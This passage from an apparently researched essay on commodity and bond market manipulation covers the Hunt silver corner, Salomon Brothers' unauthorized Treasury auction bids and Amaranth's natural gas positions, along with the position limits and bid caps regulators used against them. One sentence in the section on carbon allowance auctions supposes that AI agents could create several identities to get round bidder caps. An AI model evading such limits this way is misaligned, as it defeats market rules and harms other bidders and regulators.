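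Senator Carl Levin, who had led Senate inquiries into commodity speculation, raised this objection in 2014, arguing that if exemptions took effect as soon as a firm filed a notice, the CFTC would find it virtually impossible to check in time who controlled whom. He wanted the CFTC to review each exemption before it took effect and to allow none for stakes above 25 percent. The CFTC had proposed that majority owners apply case by case, but it dropped the idea in 2015 after companies complained that it was unworkable.

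Aggregation rules that are too broad also do harm. A company that must count all its subsidiaries' positions has to know what they are, so businesses that had traded separately would have to share information and coordinate. The CFTC cited this as one reason for widening the exemption. An overly broad rule could give these businesses the shared knowledge that a corner requires, and it would leave hedgers with fewer speculators to trade with.

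Splitting a position is a more serious danger than needless restrictions in the spot month, when a hidden owner can trap sellers, but probably a lesser one at other times. The exemption for independent managers reflects this, since it does not apply in the spot month of contracts with physical delivery. The exemption for owned companies does apply then, which is hard to justify.

The Hunt case offers some support for the staff's decision to do without routine notices, since the CFTC discovered the family's trades from position reports the Hunts had filed. But the Hunts shared a surname and an office, and staff who request notices only about accounts they already suspect are less likely to find an owner behind several unrelated company names. The relief for funds with identical strategies is harder to defend because it requires the CFTC to show that an investor evaded the limits willfully,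 whereas the court in 1979 did not require the agency to prove intent.

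## Silver in 1979 and 1980: limits imposed in the middle of a corner

In the summer of 1979, two years after the CFTC sued them for exceeding the soybean position limit, Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt were buying silver. Neither the CFTC nor the exchanges had set a position limit for silver.

The best official record of what followed is *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982), a staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates stockbrokers in the United States. The SEC's staff put the Hunt family's share of the world's silver at about 15 percent, while some popular accounts put it at more than two-thirds.

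### What the Hunts held

The brothers began buying silver in the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce and they thought it was too cheap. By the end of July 1979 they controlled about 123 million ounces. Much of their later buying went through International Metals Investment Company (IMIC), a Bermuda company formed that month, in which two Saudi investors held half the votes. By the end of December the group had more than 195 million ounces, about half of it in futures contracts of 5,000 ounces each and the rest in metal.

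| Measure, end of 1979 | Hunt group's holding as a share |
|---|---|
| Estimated world silver stocks | 15% (futures and metal) |
| Reported US silver stocks | 57% (futures and metal) |
| US industrial consumption in 1979 | 121% (futures and metal) |
| Open interest on the two main US exchanges | 9% (futures only) |
| Silver certified for delivery on those exchanges | 76% (futures only) |

*Figures from the SEC. The share of US stocks is 195 million ounces divided by 339.6 million.*

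The position of about 20,000 contracts was only 9 percent of open interest, but it covered 76 percent of the silver ready for delivery. An exchange that looked only at open interest would have seen that the trader was large but missed the danger.

Another set of buyers, the Conti group, built up positions at the same time. They were clients of the brokerage ContiCommodity and included the Brazilian investor Naji Nahas. At the end of December, according to Berkovitz, the Hunts and the Conti group together owned over half the deliverable silver in the depositories of COMEX, the main New York metals exchange. They were also long March 1980 contracts for 122 percent of all the silver there, so sellers of those contracts owed them more silver than the depositories held. If the two groups were acting together, they had a corner.

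Sellers could in principle have melted down coins and scrap, but refiners had limited capacity. Refining fees rose from 10 cents an ounce to $4, according to *The Hunt Family Silver Venture*, a Portland State University chronology based on economist Jeffrey Williams's 1995 book on the case.

The futures also brought in cash. A deposit of $30,000 controlled a contract worth more than $170,000, and each day the price rose, brokers wired the gain to the Hunts. At the end of 1979, each $1 rise in the price of silver brought the group about $97 million. By then Bunker and Herbert Hunt had received about $1.4 billion this way. At Bache, one of their largest brokers, they withdrew nearly all of the gains instead of leaving them in their accounts to cover later losses.

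### Silver Rule 7 and the order to liquidate

Silver rose from less than $10 an ounce before August 1979 to $34.45 at the end of December. In October, COMEX formed a special committee, which asked the Conti group to sell 500 of its December contracts a week. The group instead agreed to move its positions into delivery months after May 1980. In November, Herbert Hunt told the committee that he was not working with the Conti group. The Chicago Board of Trade imposed an emergency limit of 600 contracts in October, but COMEX relied on higher margins. The higher margins protected brokers but also drove out small traders, whose business would have made the market steadier.

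COMEX adopted Silver Rule 7 on January 7, 1980, under its emergency powers. The rule capped a trader at 500 contracts for the spot month or the next month, and at 2,000 contracts, or 10 million ounces, in all months combined. COMEX said that a few traders seemed to be using futures to acquire bullion, and that deliverable supply had not yet responded to the higher price. It said that as stocks shrank, positions it had once accepted "became unacceptable."

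The limit did not stop the rise. Spot silver settled at $38.75 on January 11 and at $48.70 on January 17, and it peaked at just over $50 during that day.

On January 21 COMEX restricted silver futures to liquidation, so traders could close positions but not open new ones. The Chicago Board of Trade did the same the next day for its January, February and March contracts. It also ordered holders of February contracts to cut their positions by a quarter in each of the next four weeks. The spot price fell by about $10 on January 22, to $34. On January 23, sixteen days after adopting Silver Rule 7, COMEX told brokers to add together the accounts of Bunker, Herbert and Lamar Hunt, Herbert's son Douglas, and IMIC when they applied the limits.

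A liquidation order takes away a cornerer's main advantage, the ability to wait. Almost the only buyers left are shorts closing their positions, because traders who expect a higher price can't enter the market. A holder who is also over a position limit has to sell to those shorts, even for less than the holder had hoped.

### From the peak to the default

For the next six weeks silver settled between $31 and $38.50. During January the Hunts had started taking delivery on contracts as they matured, and had also swapped futures for metal in private deals. The largest of these deals was with Philipp Brothers, a dealer owned by Engelhard Minerals & Chemicals. Philipp Brothers held a large stock of silver and had sold about 12,000 contracts to hedge it. As the price rose, it had to pay cash on the futures every day, while its gain on the metal was only on paper. It feared it might have to raise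 another $3 billion.

In mid-January the Hunts agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces from Philipp Brothers at about $36 an ounce, below the market price. In return they handed over 5,698 long contracts, which Philipp Brothers used to cancel the same number of its short contracts. The Hunts agreed to pay in installments, including $434 million on March 31.

The family increased its net borrowing against silver by $896 million between January 17 and March 27, to $1.4 billion, to pay for metal and margin calls. Some lenders refused. Barclays turned down a request for $100 million in early March, partly because it would have held so much silver as security that selling it would have pushed down the price.

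Silver began to fall again on March 10. On March 17 the Hunts told Bache they did not have the cash for a $44 million margin call, and gave it silver instead. By March 26 they had stopped paying their brokers altogether. By March 27 the spot price had dropped to $10.80.

Daily price limits had hidden the shortfall in the Hunts' accounts. For much of March, contracts for later months could fall by only $1 a day, while the spot price could fall freely. Brokers valued the Hunts' futures at the later months' official prices. On that basis, the family's accounts at Bache's brokerage arm had $130 million to spare on March 14. At the spot price, the only price at which anyone would trade, they were $107 million short. The brokerage had only $38 million more capital than the rules required.

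The SEC staff reported that Bache asked COMEX on March 27 not to open the silver market, but COMEX opened it as usual. Brokers then sold most of the Hunts' remaining futures. The brothers and IMIC owed about $1.75 billion, not counting margin calls. To settle with Engelhard, they gave up 8.5 million ounces of silver and a share of their oil rights in the Canadian Arctic. Placid Oil, which Hunt family trusts owned, borrowed $1.1 billion from 13 banks to pay off most of the rest.

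### Did the exchange end a corner or cause the crash?

The Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80* (1985) credited COMEX's position limits with breaking the silver craze. Herbert Hunt blamed the exchanges for the crash. In testimony to a House subcommittee in May 1980, published as *W. Herbert Hunt on the Great Silver Swindle*, he denied trying to corner the market. He said high margins had shut out small buyers and the limits had then forced large holders to sell, leaving him "a seller without buyers." He asked whether members of the COMEX board had changed the rules because they held short positions.

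Traders and unnamed officials made similar accusations in Reason's *The Silver Trading Caper* (1980). They pointed to dealers whose banks were tiring of lending them money for margin calls. One COMEX member said his moderate-sized firm had received a $90 million margin call. Robert Martin, a CFTC commissioner, told the magazine that the agency had worried mainly that short sellers would be unable to meet their obligations.

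Several of the exchanges' governors, or their employers, had large short positions. The CFTC told Congress in 1982 that its review had found no evidence that would prove a conflict of interest on the part of any board member, but these governors did have one, because they were voting on rules that moved the price. This does not show that the order was wrong, since any measure that ends a corner helps the trapped sellers, and a board with no positions in silver might have voted the same way.

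The timing also counts against Hunt's account. The liquidation order probably caused most of the fall on January 22, but the longer fall began seven weeks later, after COMEX had lifted the order in mid-February, according to Reason. By then high prices had changed both supply and demand. The Silver Institute, an industry association, reports that industrial use dropped from 449 million ounces in 1978 to 362 million in 1980, while people sold old coins and scrap. The surplus in 1980 was 207 million ounces, more than the Hunts' entire position at the end of 1979.

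COMEX made the Hunts' position harder to keep by doubling the deposit on positions as large as theirs to $60,000 a contract, starting February 4 at some brokers. The deposit was about 35 percent of a contract's value when silver was at $34, but 71 percent at the mid-March price of $17. COMEX did not cut margins until March 26, when it lowered them by a third after Bache asked for relief. The Hunts probably could not have held out against the new supply for long in any case, because they were paying for metal with short-term loans.

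Hunt also testified that he had generally finished buying futures before July 1979, when silver cost about $8.50 an ounce. This is hard to reconcile with the SEC's figures, which show that IMIC acquired 57 million ounces between July and December.

### The verdicts, and how much of the rise the Hunts caused

In February 1985 the CFTC charged the two brothers, IMIC, Nahas, three other people and a Geneva investment firm with manipulating silver. It alleged that their positions had played a significant role in driving the price from under $9 to $50. The Hunts called the charges baseless. Bunker Hunt settled in December 1989 for a $10 million penalty and a trading ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt* (1989). The CFTC was to collect the money only after he had paid his tax debts.

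A private lawsuit reached a verdict first. The plaintiff, Minpeco, a minerals company owned by the Peruvian government, had sold silver futures in the autumn of 1979 and bought them back at a large loss. In August 1988 a jury in New York found that the three Hunt brothers, IMIC and Mahmoud Fustok, another investor, had conspired to manipulate and monopolize the market. The judgment was for more than $132 million.

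In *Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt* (1989), Judge Lasker refused to overturn the jury's verdict. The defendants objected that the jury had measured their dominance against too small a market, consisting of three contract months and the silver in exchange warehouses. Their witnesses said that holders could make other silver deliverable very quickly, while Minpeco's expert said this took a few weeks. The monopoly charge depended on this question, because a trader can dominate the smaller market while holding a small share of one that includes the other silver. Lasker left the question to the jury.

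He accepted that Minpeco had not proved the defendants controlled all 48 accounts in its analysis. But the 17 disputed accounts made up only about 12 percent of the group's trading in one contract month and 2 to 4 percent in the other two, so he let the verdict stand.

Minpeco's expert, the Harvard economist Hendrik Houthakker, also gave the best-known estimate of the effect on prices. He testified that, without manipulation, political and economic events would have raised the price of silver by only one or two dollars. If so, the scheme caused nearly all of the roughly $40 rise. The jury awarded Minpeco about 63 percent of the futures losses it claimed.

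Bredin, Potì and Salvador (2023), in *Revisiting the Silver Crisis*, reached almost the opposite conclusion, that there is very little evidence of manipulation. They modeled monthly silver prices from 1974 to 1990 as driven by three kinds of trader. Long-term investors value silver for the benefits of holding it, speculators make a rational forecast of the next price change, and manipulators expect the reverse of that forecast. The model gives more weight to whichever kind of trader has recently fitted the data best. Manipulators never had more than half the weight, and they had little in the run-up to the crisis, when speculators mattered most.

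But this definition does not describe a corner. A trader who has bought up the deliverable silver correctly expects the price to rise, so the model would count that trader as a speculator. The model also has only about a dozen monthly observations for the crisis itself, too few to distinguish a corner from a well-timed bet on inflation.

Bredin and colleagues quote a more telling complaint from Williams, who testified for the defense. He argued that nobody had identified which kind of manipulation the Hunts had supposedly carried out, and that this had affected the whole trial. An economist who doesn't know the kind of manipulation cannot easily estimate what the price would have been without it.

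Other people were buying silver too, because inflation, the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made them want to hold precious metals, but the Hunts' purchases were very large compared with what was available. The Silver Institute puts the surplus of new supply over industrial and other use in 1979 at 28.9 million ounces. The Hunt brothers and IMIC added about 46 million ounces of metal in the second half of that year, as well as new futures. Their buying must have raised the price considerably, but no published estimate convincingly separates its effect from that of other buyers.

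### Capping a position that already exists

Walter Goldschmidt, ContiCommodity's chairman, told the U.S. Senate hearing *Price Volatility in the Silver Futures Market* (1980) that position limits would have helped if the exchanges had imposed them in September 1979, when the clearinghouses already knew how large the positions were. Imposing them later, on traders who already held more than the limit, was "tantamount to forced liquidation," he said. He had an interest in making this argument because his customers included some of the largest buyers, but the argument is sound.

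If a trader holds 20,000 contracts and the exchange imposes a limit of 2,000 that applies at once, the trader has to sell 18,000 contracts. Buyers know this and can wait for a lower price. The cap then causes the disorderly sale it was meant to prevent, and the trader's losses can spread to brokers and lenders. If the exchange exempts existing positions, it avoids the sale but leaves the corner in place.

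Gradual cuts, like those Chicago ordered for February contracts, are a compromise that works better when delivery is months away. As delivery approaches, a schedule slow enough to protect the price may let the holder demand delivery before the cuts have much effect.

The holder can also comply without giving up any silver. The deal with Philipp Brothers removed 5,698 contracts from the Hunts' futures position and replaced them with the same amount of metal, which the limit did not cover. The deal helped the market by relieving a trapped seller, but it left the Hunts with a $434 million payment they could not make. News of that default was the main worry of bankers and the Federal Reserve at the end of March.

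### The 1981 rule and its relaxation

In December 1980 the CFTC proposed that exchanges set limits on every futures contract that did not already have a federal one, and it adopted the rule in 1981. The CFTC wrote in its proposal that limits "may have" prevented the consequences of the silver collapse. The general argument was that a market's ability to absorb a position depends on the position's size relative to the market, so 2,000 contracts might be harmless in one market and overwhelming in another. That is a good reason to set each limit separately.

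Critics replied that the CFTC had not shown that limits protect markets, and that it was applying the lesson of silver to commodities with plentiful deliverable supplies. The agency answered the request for evidence weakly, mainly by citing Congress's findings and its own long experience with limits.

A cap would probably have made the Hunts' scheme much harder. At 2,000 contracts, each $1 rise in the silver price would have brought them $10 million in cash instead of $97 million, and they would have had to pay for most of their silver in full or borrow against it. The scheme would still have been possible, because the cap did not cover metal or the forward contracts they held in London and Zurich.

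In 1984 the CFTC let COMEX triple its silver limits to 1,500 contracts in the spot month and 6,000 overall. Exchanges began switching from limits to accountability levels in January 1992, first for some interest-rate and currency contracts at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which traded in very deep markets by then, and six months later for certain metals and energy contracts. COMEX replaced its overall limit on silver with an accountability level of 7,500 contracts, later reduced to 6,000, and kept the hard limit of 1,500 for the spot month.

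The CFTC wrote this approach into its rules in 1999. Exchanges still had to cap spot-month positions at no more than a quarter of estimated deliverable supply. In 2000 Congress let exchanges choose between limits and accountability levels "where necessary and appropriate."

This follows from the CFTC's reasoning in 1981, since a deeper market can absorb larger positions. But Goldschmidt told the Senate that in the 1970s most people in the futures business had seen no need for limits on silver because it was such a large, worldwide market. Between August 1979 and January 1980, average daily trading on COMEX fell by 56 percent, to 7,717 contracts, and average open interest fell by 31 percent. At the start of January the Hunt group's futures position equaled more than two and a half days of all silver trading on the exchange. An exchange that sets an accountability level from trading in ordinary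 months will overestimate how much the market can absorb when a large holder has to sell.

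## Salomon Brothers in 1991: a 35 percent cap on bids for US government debt

The US Treasury had limited what one bidder could buy at its debt auctions since 1962, whereas COMEX had no cap on silver when the Hunts started buying. In 1990 and 1991 Salomon Brothers, one of the largest bond dealers in New York, got around the Treasury's limit by placing bids in the names of customers who had not authorized them. The *Joint Report on the Government Securities Market* (1992), by the Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve, is the fullest official account of the market and the affair.

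### Selling notes before they exist

The Treasury borrows by auctioning bills, notes and bonds. Each large bidder states an amount and the yield, or annual return, it will accept. The Treasury fills the lowest yields first, because they cost it least, and works upward until it has sold the whole issue. Bids at the highest accepted yield usually total more than the amount left, so the Treasury gives each of those bidders the same fraction of its bid. In 1991 each winner paid the price implied by its own bid.

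Once the Treasury announces an issue, dealers start selling it to customers before the auction, for delivery on the issue date. They expect to buy what they owe at the auction or soon after. This "when-issued" trading resembles a futures market, and it helps the Treasury by showing how much demand there is and spreading the sale over more days. The primary dealers, 38 firms that traded directly with the Federal Reserve, were short as a group before every note and bond auction from January 1990 to September 1991. On average they had already sold nearly 40 percent of what they later bought for themselves.

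Suppose dealers have sold $4 billion of a $12 billion issue in advance, and one buyer then takes $11 billion at the auction. The dealers can get at most $1 billion elsewhere. They cannot deliver a nearly identical note that matures a month later, because they promised this one. They must buy the other $3 billion from the large holder or borrow it.

A dealer borrows a note by lending its owner cash against it, usually overnight, and normally earns close to the market interest rate on the cash. If the note is scarce, its owner can borrow the cash at a much lower rate, and also gains from the note's higher price.

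### From a cap on awards to a cap on bids

By 1990 the rule stopped any bidder from receiving more than 35 percent of an issue, but it allowed bids of any size. Large bidders used this to crowd out others at the highest accepted yield. Suppose $4 billion of a $10 billion issue remains at that yield, and other bidders want $4 billion. If a firm bids for $3.5 billion, bids total $7.5 billion, so each bidder gets 53 percent of its bid and the firm receives $1.9 billion. If the firm bids for $12 billion, each bidder gets 25 percent. The firm receives $3 billion, still within the cap, and the others get $1 billion.

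In July 1990 Salomon bid for more than an entire issue of 30-year bonds from the Resolution Funding Corporation, a federal body that raised money to deal with failed savings banks. The Treasury then announced that it would recognize bids from one bidder at any one yield for no more than 35 percent of an issue.

Paul Mozer, who ran Salomon's government bond desk, had ordered the oversized bids. He complained to Treasury officials and the press, and protested at the next day's auction by entering 11 bids for the maximum amount, all at yields too high to win. The SEC's *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992), an order against Salomon's chairman and two other executives, describes this episode.

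### Bids in other people's names

The new rule limited each bidder to 35 percent of an issue at a given yield. On February 21, 1991, at a $9 billion auction of five-year notes, Salomon got around the limit by also bidding in the names of two customers, Quantum Fund and Mercury Asset Management, without their knowledge. It bid $3.15 billion for itself and the same amount, at the same yield, for each customer. The three bids totaled 105 percent of the issue. Each received 54 percent of its amount, which gave Salomon 56.7 percent of the issue.

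To hide the false bids, Mozer had a clerk write tickets "selling" the notes to the two customers and then back to Salomon at the same price. He also told the clerk to hold back the confirmations the customers would normally have received.

| Auction | Size of issue | Salomon's own bid | False bids | Salomon's share of the issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 27, 1990, four-year notes | $8.5 billion | $2.975 billion | $1 billion | 24% |
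| February 7, 1991, 30-year bonds | $11 billion | $2.331 billion | $1 billion | 30% at most |
| February 21, 1991, five-year notes | $9 billion | $3.15 billion | $6.3 billion | 57% |
| April 25, 1991, five-year notes | $9 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | more than 35% |
| May 22, 1991, two-year notes | $12.255 billion | $4.2 billion | $0.5 billion | 42%, including notes bought in advance |

*Figures from the SEC and from the joint report by the Treasury Department, SEC and Federal Reserve.*

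These are the five auctions that Salomon admitted to in August 1991. The SEC later alleged that Salomon made ten false bids in nine auctions, starting in August 1989, and illegally acquired $9.5 billion of securities through them.

According to Salomon, the false bid of February 7 began as a practical joke on a retiring sales manager. A colleague arranged a fake $1 billion customer order that was supposed to go missing. A clerk misunderstood and submitted it, and the Treasury sold $870 million of bonds to a customer that had not meant to buy any.

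The Treasury almost discovered the February 21 fraud by accident. S.G. Warburg, a dealer in the same corporate group as Mercury, had bid $100 million at the same yield as the Mercury bid. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York noticed that the two bids together exceeded 35 percent of the issue. The Treasury Department's *Chronology of Events Involving Salomon Brothers* (1991) shows that officials then spent seven weeks deciding whether Warburg and Mercury were one bidder or two. An analyst called Salomon, which blamed a clerical mistake over the customer's name. He also called Warburg, but did not mention the Mercury bid. The chronology does not record anyone asking Mercury whether it had bid.

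On April 17 the Treasury told Mercury in a letter that it would treat the two firms as one bidder in future. The letter gave details of the $3.15 billion bid, and Mozer received a copy. He told Mercury's director that a clerk had entered the wrong name and asked him to keep the matter confidential. The director, the one outsider who could have exposed the bid, accepted the explanation and agreed.

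Mozer then admitted one false bid to his superior, John Meriwether. Within a week, Salomon's chairman, John Gutfreund, and its president, Thomas Strauss, also knew. The firm's chief lawyer, Donald Feuerstein, told them that the bid appeared to be a crime and that they should report it. They agreed, but nobody reported it for more than three months. Nobody investigated Mozer either, because each executive assumed that another would. The day after his confession, Mozer submitted the false bid of April 25.

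### The May auction

On May 22 the Treasury auctioned $12.255 billion of two-year notes. Dealers had been trading them in advance at a yield of about 6.83 percent, and Salomon bid 6.81 percent. It bid $4.2 billion for itself, $4.287 billion for Quantum, $2 billion for Tiger Management (another investment fund), and $130 million for other customers. The Treasury filled these bids in full, so Salomon and its customers received 87 percent of the issue.

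Salomon broke the rules in two ways. Tiger had authorized only $1.5 billion, and Salomon kept the other $500 million. Salomon also hid notes it had bought before the auction, which should have reduced its award. The joint report puts those notes at $590 million, and the SEC's later order at $485 million. By the SEC's count, Salomon ended up with 42.3 percent of the issue for itself, about $900 million more than the cap allowed.

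But these violations explain little of the concentration. If Salomon had reported its position and left out the false part of Tiger's bid, it and its customers would still have received about 79 percent. Quantum and Tiger had placed large bids of their own, each within the cap.

Salomon had also agreed to lend its customers the money for their purchases, according to the firm's statement to Congress (Los Angeles Times, 1991). A borrower in such a deal hands over the notes as security, so Salomon could decide who else might borrow them. Salomon said it held 94 percent of the issue, counting the financed notes and further purchases after the auction. It borrowed against the notes at one to two percentage points below the normal market rate, which saved it roughly $190,000 to $390,000 a week on each $1 billion of notes.

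The Justice Department also alleged that in June and July Salomon and other, unnamed holders agreed to coordinate their trading to keep notes off the market. Salomon settled the case without admitting guilt. Under the aggregation rules for futures, such an agreement would make the holders count as one trader, but the auction cap applied only to the day of the auction.

### Exposure and penalties

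The New York Fed noticed the concentration on the day of the auction, and dealers soon complained that they could not find notes. On May 29 the Treasury alerted the SEC. Salomon hired a law firm in July after facing questions from several agencies, and the lawyers found the earlier false bids by reviewing past auctions. Salomon disclosed some of the violations on August 9 and dismissed Mozer that day.

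Gutfreund, Strauss and Meriwether resigned on August 18, and Feuerstein followed five days later. The investor Warren Buffett took over as chairman. Also on August 18, the Treasury barred Salomon from its auctions. A few hours later, after the board had acted, the Treasury let the firm bid again for its own account but not for customers.

In May 1992 Salomon agreed to pay $290 million, of which $190 million was fines and forfeitures and $100 million went to a fund for victims. The Justice Department brought no criminal charges against the firm, citing its cooperation. The New York Fed suspended its dealings with Salomon as a primary dealer for 60 days, according to American Banker's *Solomon Accepts $290 Million Fine, 60-Day Suspension as Primary Dealer*. In December the SEC fined Gutfreund $100,000 and barred him from running a securities firm again. It fined Strauss $75,000 and suspended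 him for six months, and fined Meriwether $50,000 and suspended him for three.

### How far the squeeze moved the price

Two studies measured the effect by comparing the price of the May notes with an estimate of their price in a competitive market. Jegadeesh (1993), in *Treasury Auction Bids and the Salomon Squeeze*, found that the notes were priced significantly too high for the four weeks after issue. He also found that bidders in other auctions paid slightly more on average than dealers were offering for the same securities afterwards, which counts against press claims that dealers routinely colluded to buy cheaply.

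Jordan and Jordan (1996), in *Salomon Brothers and the May 1991 Treasury Auction*, reasoned that two identical sets of government payments should cost the same. They found that the notes sold in the auction were overpriced by 0.16 to 0.25 percent of face value for about six weeks, or $1,600 to $2,500 per $1 million of notes and $20 million to $30 million on the whole issue. They attribute Salomon's control of at least 86 percent of the issue to improper bidding, an explanation that overstates the role of the false bids.

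These distortions are small compared with the one in silver prices in 1980, perhaps partly because the penalty for failing to deliver was light. In *Strategic Trading Behavior and Price Distortion in a Manipulated Market*, a study of a British bond squeeze in 1998, Merrick, Naik and Yadav note that futures exchanges heavily fined sellers who failed to deliver, but the ordinary bond market did not. A dealer who failed to deliver a Treasury note lost only the interest on the payment it was waiting for. This limited what a holder could charge, much as the cost of hauling in distant corn does in Chicago.

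The Treasury gained at first, because selling the notes at 6.81 percent instead of 6.83 saved it about $2.5 million a year. The agencies worried about later auctions, because dealers who fear a squeeze may stop selling in advance, and the Treasury would then have to offer higher yields. They estimated that raising its borrowing costs by just one hundredth of a percentage point would cost taxpayers more than $300 million a year. Neither study measured whether the squeeze raised borrowing costs at later auctions.

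### The rule today

The cap is still 35 percent, both for the amount bid at any one yield and for the total award. The Treasury subtracts from the award limit what the bidder already has, including notes bought in advance and futures or forward contracts that require delivery of the same security. In an example from the Treasury Department's *Treasury Auction Rules*, one bidder can receive at most $7 billion of a $20 billion issue, or $5 billion if it already holds $2 billion.

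The cap does not stop anyone from buying more after the auction. The notes that the Treasury sold in April 1991 also became scarce, although no bidder had bought an unusually large share of them at the auction. That squeeze began almost four weeks later, apparently because holders would not lend their notes.

In their 1992 report, the agencies considered position limits on newly issued securities but preferred to try having the Treasury end shortages by selling more of the same note, which a corn exchange cannot do. This is called reopening the issue. The Treasury had decided against it in May 1991 because it feared that bidders would demand higher yields if the supply could change later, and that it would raise cash it did not need. The new policy was to reopen any issue with an acute and lasting shortage, whether or not anyone had caused it. The agencies conceded that this favors dealers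 who sell short, since the Treasury would limit their losses but not those of buyers.

The agencies disagreed about adding a power to make large holders report their positions. The Treasury and the SEC wanted it as a backup. The Federal Reserve Board thought that reopening made it unnecessary and that officials would find it hard to resist using it. Congress granted the power in 1993. The Treasury can now name a security and a threshold of at least 10 percent of the issue, and anyone who controls that much must report to the New York Fed within days. Futures traders face daily reporting, whereas these on-demand reports reveal a large holder only after officials have become suspicious.

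In 1992 the Treasury also began to test uniform pricing, in which every winning bidder pays the same price, and it has priced its auctions this way since 1998. In *Discriminatory versus Uniform Treasury Auctions*, Nyborg and Sundaresan (1996) found more when-issued trading before the uniform auctions and calmer trading after them. They inferred that uniform pricing gives bidders more information and makes squeezes less likely, but this evidence is indirect.

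Auctions of carbon allowances (permits to emit greenhouse gases) have lower caps than the Treasury's 35 percent. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, run by a group of northeastern US states, limits a bidder and its affiliates to 25 percent of the allowances in an auction. California also sets 25 percent for companies that need allowances to cover their own emissions, but only 4 percent for other investors. It separately limits how many allowances a company and its affiliates may hold, so a bidder cannot buy the rest after the auction. A firm using false names would need four to buy a whole issue under a 25 percent cap, compared with three under the Treasury's. The extra name adds little protection if identities are easy to create, as they may be for AI agents that can act under several.

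### Checking who is bidding

The 1992 reforms made it much harder for dealers to bid in customers' names without their knowledge. A customer that won more than $500 million had to confirm its bid in writing to the Federal Reserve by 10 the next morning. If the dealer had also won more than a quarter of the issue for itself, Federal Reserve staff would telephone the customer. The written confirmation would probably have exposed the bids of February 21, since Quantum and Mercury would each have had to confirm a purchase they knew nothing about. Federal Reserve staff would not have had to telephone them, because Salomon won only 19 percent of that issue in its own name.

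Checking that a customer exists and placed the bid does not show whom the customer is buying for. The 1992 report describes a separate abuse of the rule that let small investors buy up to a set amount at the average yield. Some trading firms submitted the maximum bid in the name of one employee after another, then sold the notes immediately. The firms said that every bid was authorized and that there was no prior agreement, and a telephone call to the employees would have confirmed the bids.

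Current rules therefore combine the bids and holdings of accounts under common control. A fund manager who bids through several funds is treated as one bidder, but the Treasury has to learn who controls the funds. In 1991 it took seven weeks to settle that question for two firms with a common parent. The current rules would not have combined Quantum and Tiger with Salomon, since the two funds were independent of Salomon and wanted most of the notes that it bought for them. To combine them, the Treasury would have needed a rule about who finances a purchase and controls the notes afterwards.

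## Natural gas in 2006: Amaranth and the limits of accountability levels

Unlike the Treasury in 1991, which did not know that Salomon was behind its customers' bids, the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) knew in 2006 which trader held the largest natural gas position on its books and let it grow for months. The trader was Amaranth Advisors, a Connecticut hedge fund (a private investment pool for institutions and the wealthy) with about $8 billion. Its collapse that September is the best-documented test of accountability levels. Most of the evidence comes from *Excessive Speculation in the Natural Gas Market* (2007), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, whose staff subpoenaed and analyzed records of several million trades.

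### A bet on the gap between winter and summer

Americans burn the most gas in winter, so futures for winter months usually cost more than futures for the rest of the year. Amaranth bet that this gap would widen. It bought January 2007 contracts and sold November 2006 contracts, and it bought March 2007 and sold April 2007. Each pair of positions, called a spread, makes money if the price gap between the two contracts grows, whether overall gas prices rise or fall. The heating season ends in March and storage starts to refill in April, so the gap between those two months swings sharply. Traders call the March-April bet "the widowmaker" because of these swings.

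Hurricanes Katrina and Rita had made Amaranth's gas traders rich in 2005. But January 2006 was the warmest on record in the United States, and by April 1 storage held nearly 40 percent more gas than the average of the previous five years. Amaranth's traders still expected growing demand, pipeline bottlenecks and bad weather to make winter gas scarce. Rival traders told the Senate staff that this view was not unreasonable in early 2006, but they did not know how large the fund's positions were.

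One NYMEX contract covers 10,000 million British thermal units (MMBtu), so a one-cent change in the price per MMBtu is worth $100. By the end of February, Amaranth held nearly 70 percent of the open interest in the November contract and nearly 60 percent in the January contract. At times it held about 40 percent of all NYMEX contracts for the coming winter. In late July it was long about 80,000 January contracts across the two exchanges where it traded, equal to nearly as much gas as all American households used in January. On August 25 it was short about 112,000 October contracts, and by August 29 it was short about 105,000 September contracts.

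In April the fund's energy trades earned over $1 billion. In May it tried to take some of the profit but found few buyers, because it had done so much of the buying itself. It lost $1.16 billion in the last week of that month. Its traders estimated that getting out would cost perhaps another $1 billion, and they decided to wait, then bought more.

### Seven months of reviews

NYMEX had a hard limit of 1,000 contracts, but only for the last three days of a contract's trading. Before that, it reviewed any trader whose net position exceeded an accountability level of 12,000 contracts, in one month or all months combined. Amaranth had an exemption that raised its limit for the last three days to 2,500. NYMEX gave such exemptions for offsetting related swaps as well as for hedging physical gas, so a hedge fund could qualify.

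| Date in 2006 | What Amaranth held or traded on NYMEX | NYMEX's response |
|---|---|---|
| February 23 | Short 3,646 March contracts, 1,146 over its limit | Warning letter on March 13 |
| April 7 | Short about 32,000 May contracts, against a review level already raised to 25,000 | An official advised against raising the level again, and Amaranth began to cut |
| April 26 | Sold 2,517 May contracts in the last four minutes of regular trading | Letter on August 2 asking for an explanation |
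| May 23 and 26 | Short 8,488 and then long 3,363 June contracts, against a limit of 2,500 | Second warning letter (NYMEX withdrew the May 23 violation in July) |
| June 1 | Net long about 34,000 contracts in all months, against a level of 23,000 | An official recommended raising the level to 40,000 |
| June 13 | 41 to 79 percent of open interest in five months | No order to reduce |
| July 24 | 22 to 81 percent of open interest in six months | No order to reduce |
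| August 8 to 11 | 45 percent of September and up to 63 percent of October open interest | Order to reduce both |

*Figures from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.*

NYMEX was so relaxed in June and July partly because it measured the fund's share in two ways. Amaranth held 46 percent of the August futures contract, but only 22 percent once the exchange counted related options and swaps in both the fund's position and the total. In *Testimony of Dr. James Newsome* (2007), NYMEX's chief executive told senators that US exchanges normally used the wider measure. That measure makes sense because a trader's options may offset its futures, but it left out the fund's trades on the rival Intercontinental Exchange (ICE). On July 24 NYMEX could see 48,692 long January contracts but not another 25,605 on ICE.

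The review level for all months combined was poorly suited to this kind of trade because it counts net positions. A trader who is long 60,000 January contracts and short 60,000 November contracts has a net position of zero. On August 9 Amaranth assured NYMEX that it was "almost net-flat insofar as risk". On August 29 it lost nearly $600 million because the September price jumped and other months did not rise as much.

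### The order to reduce

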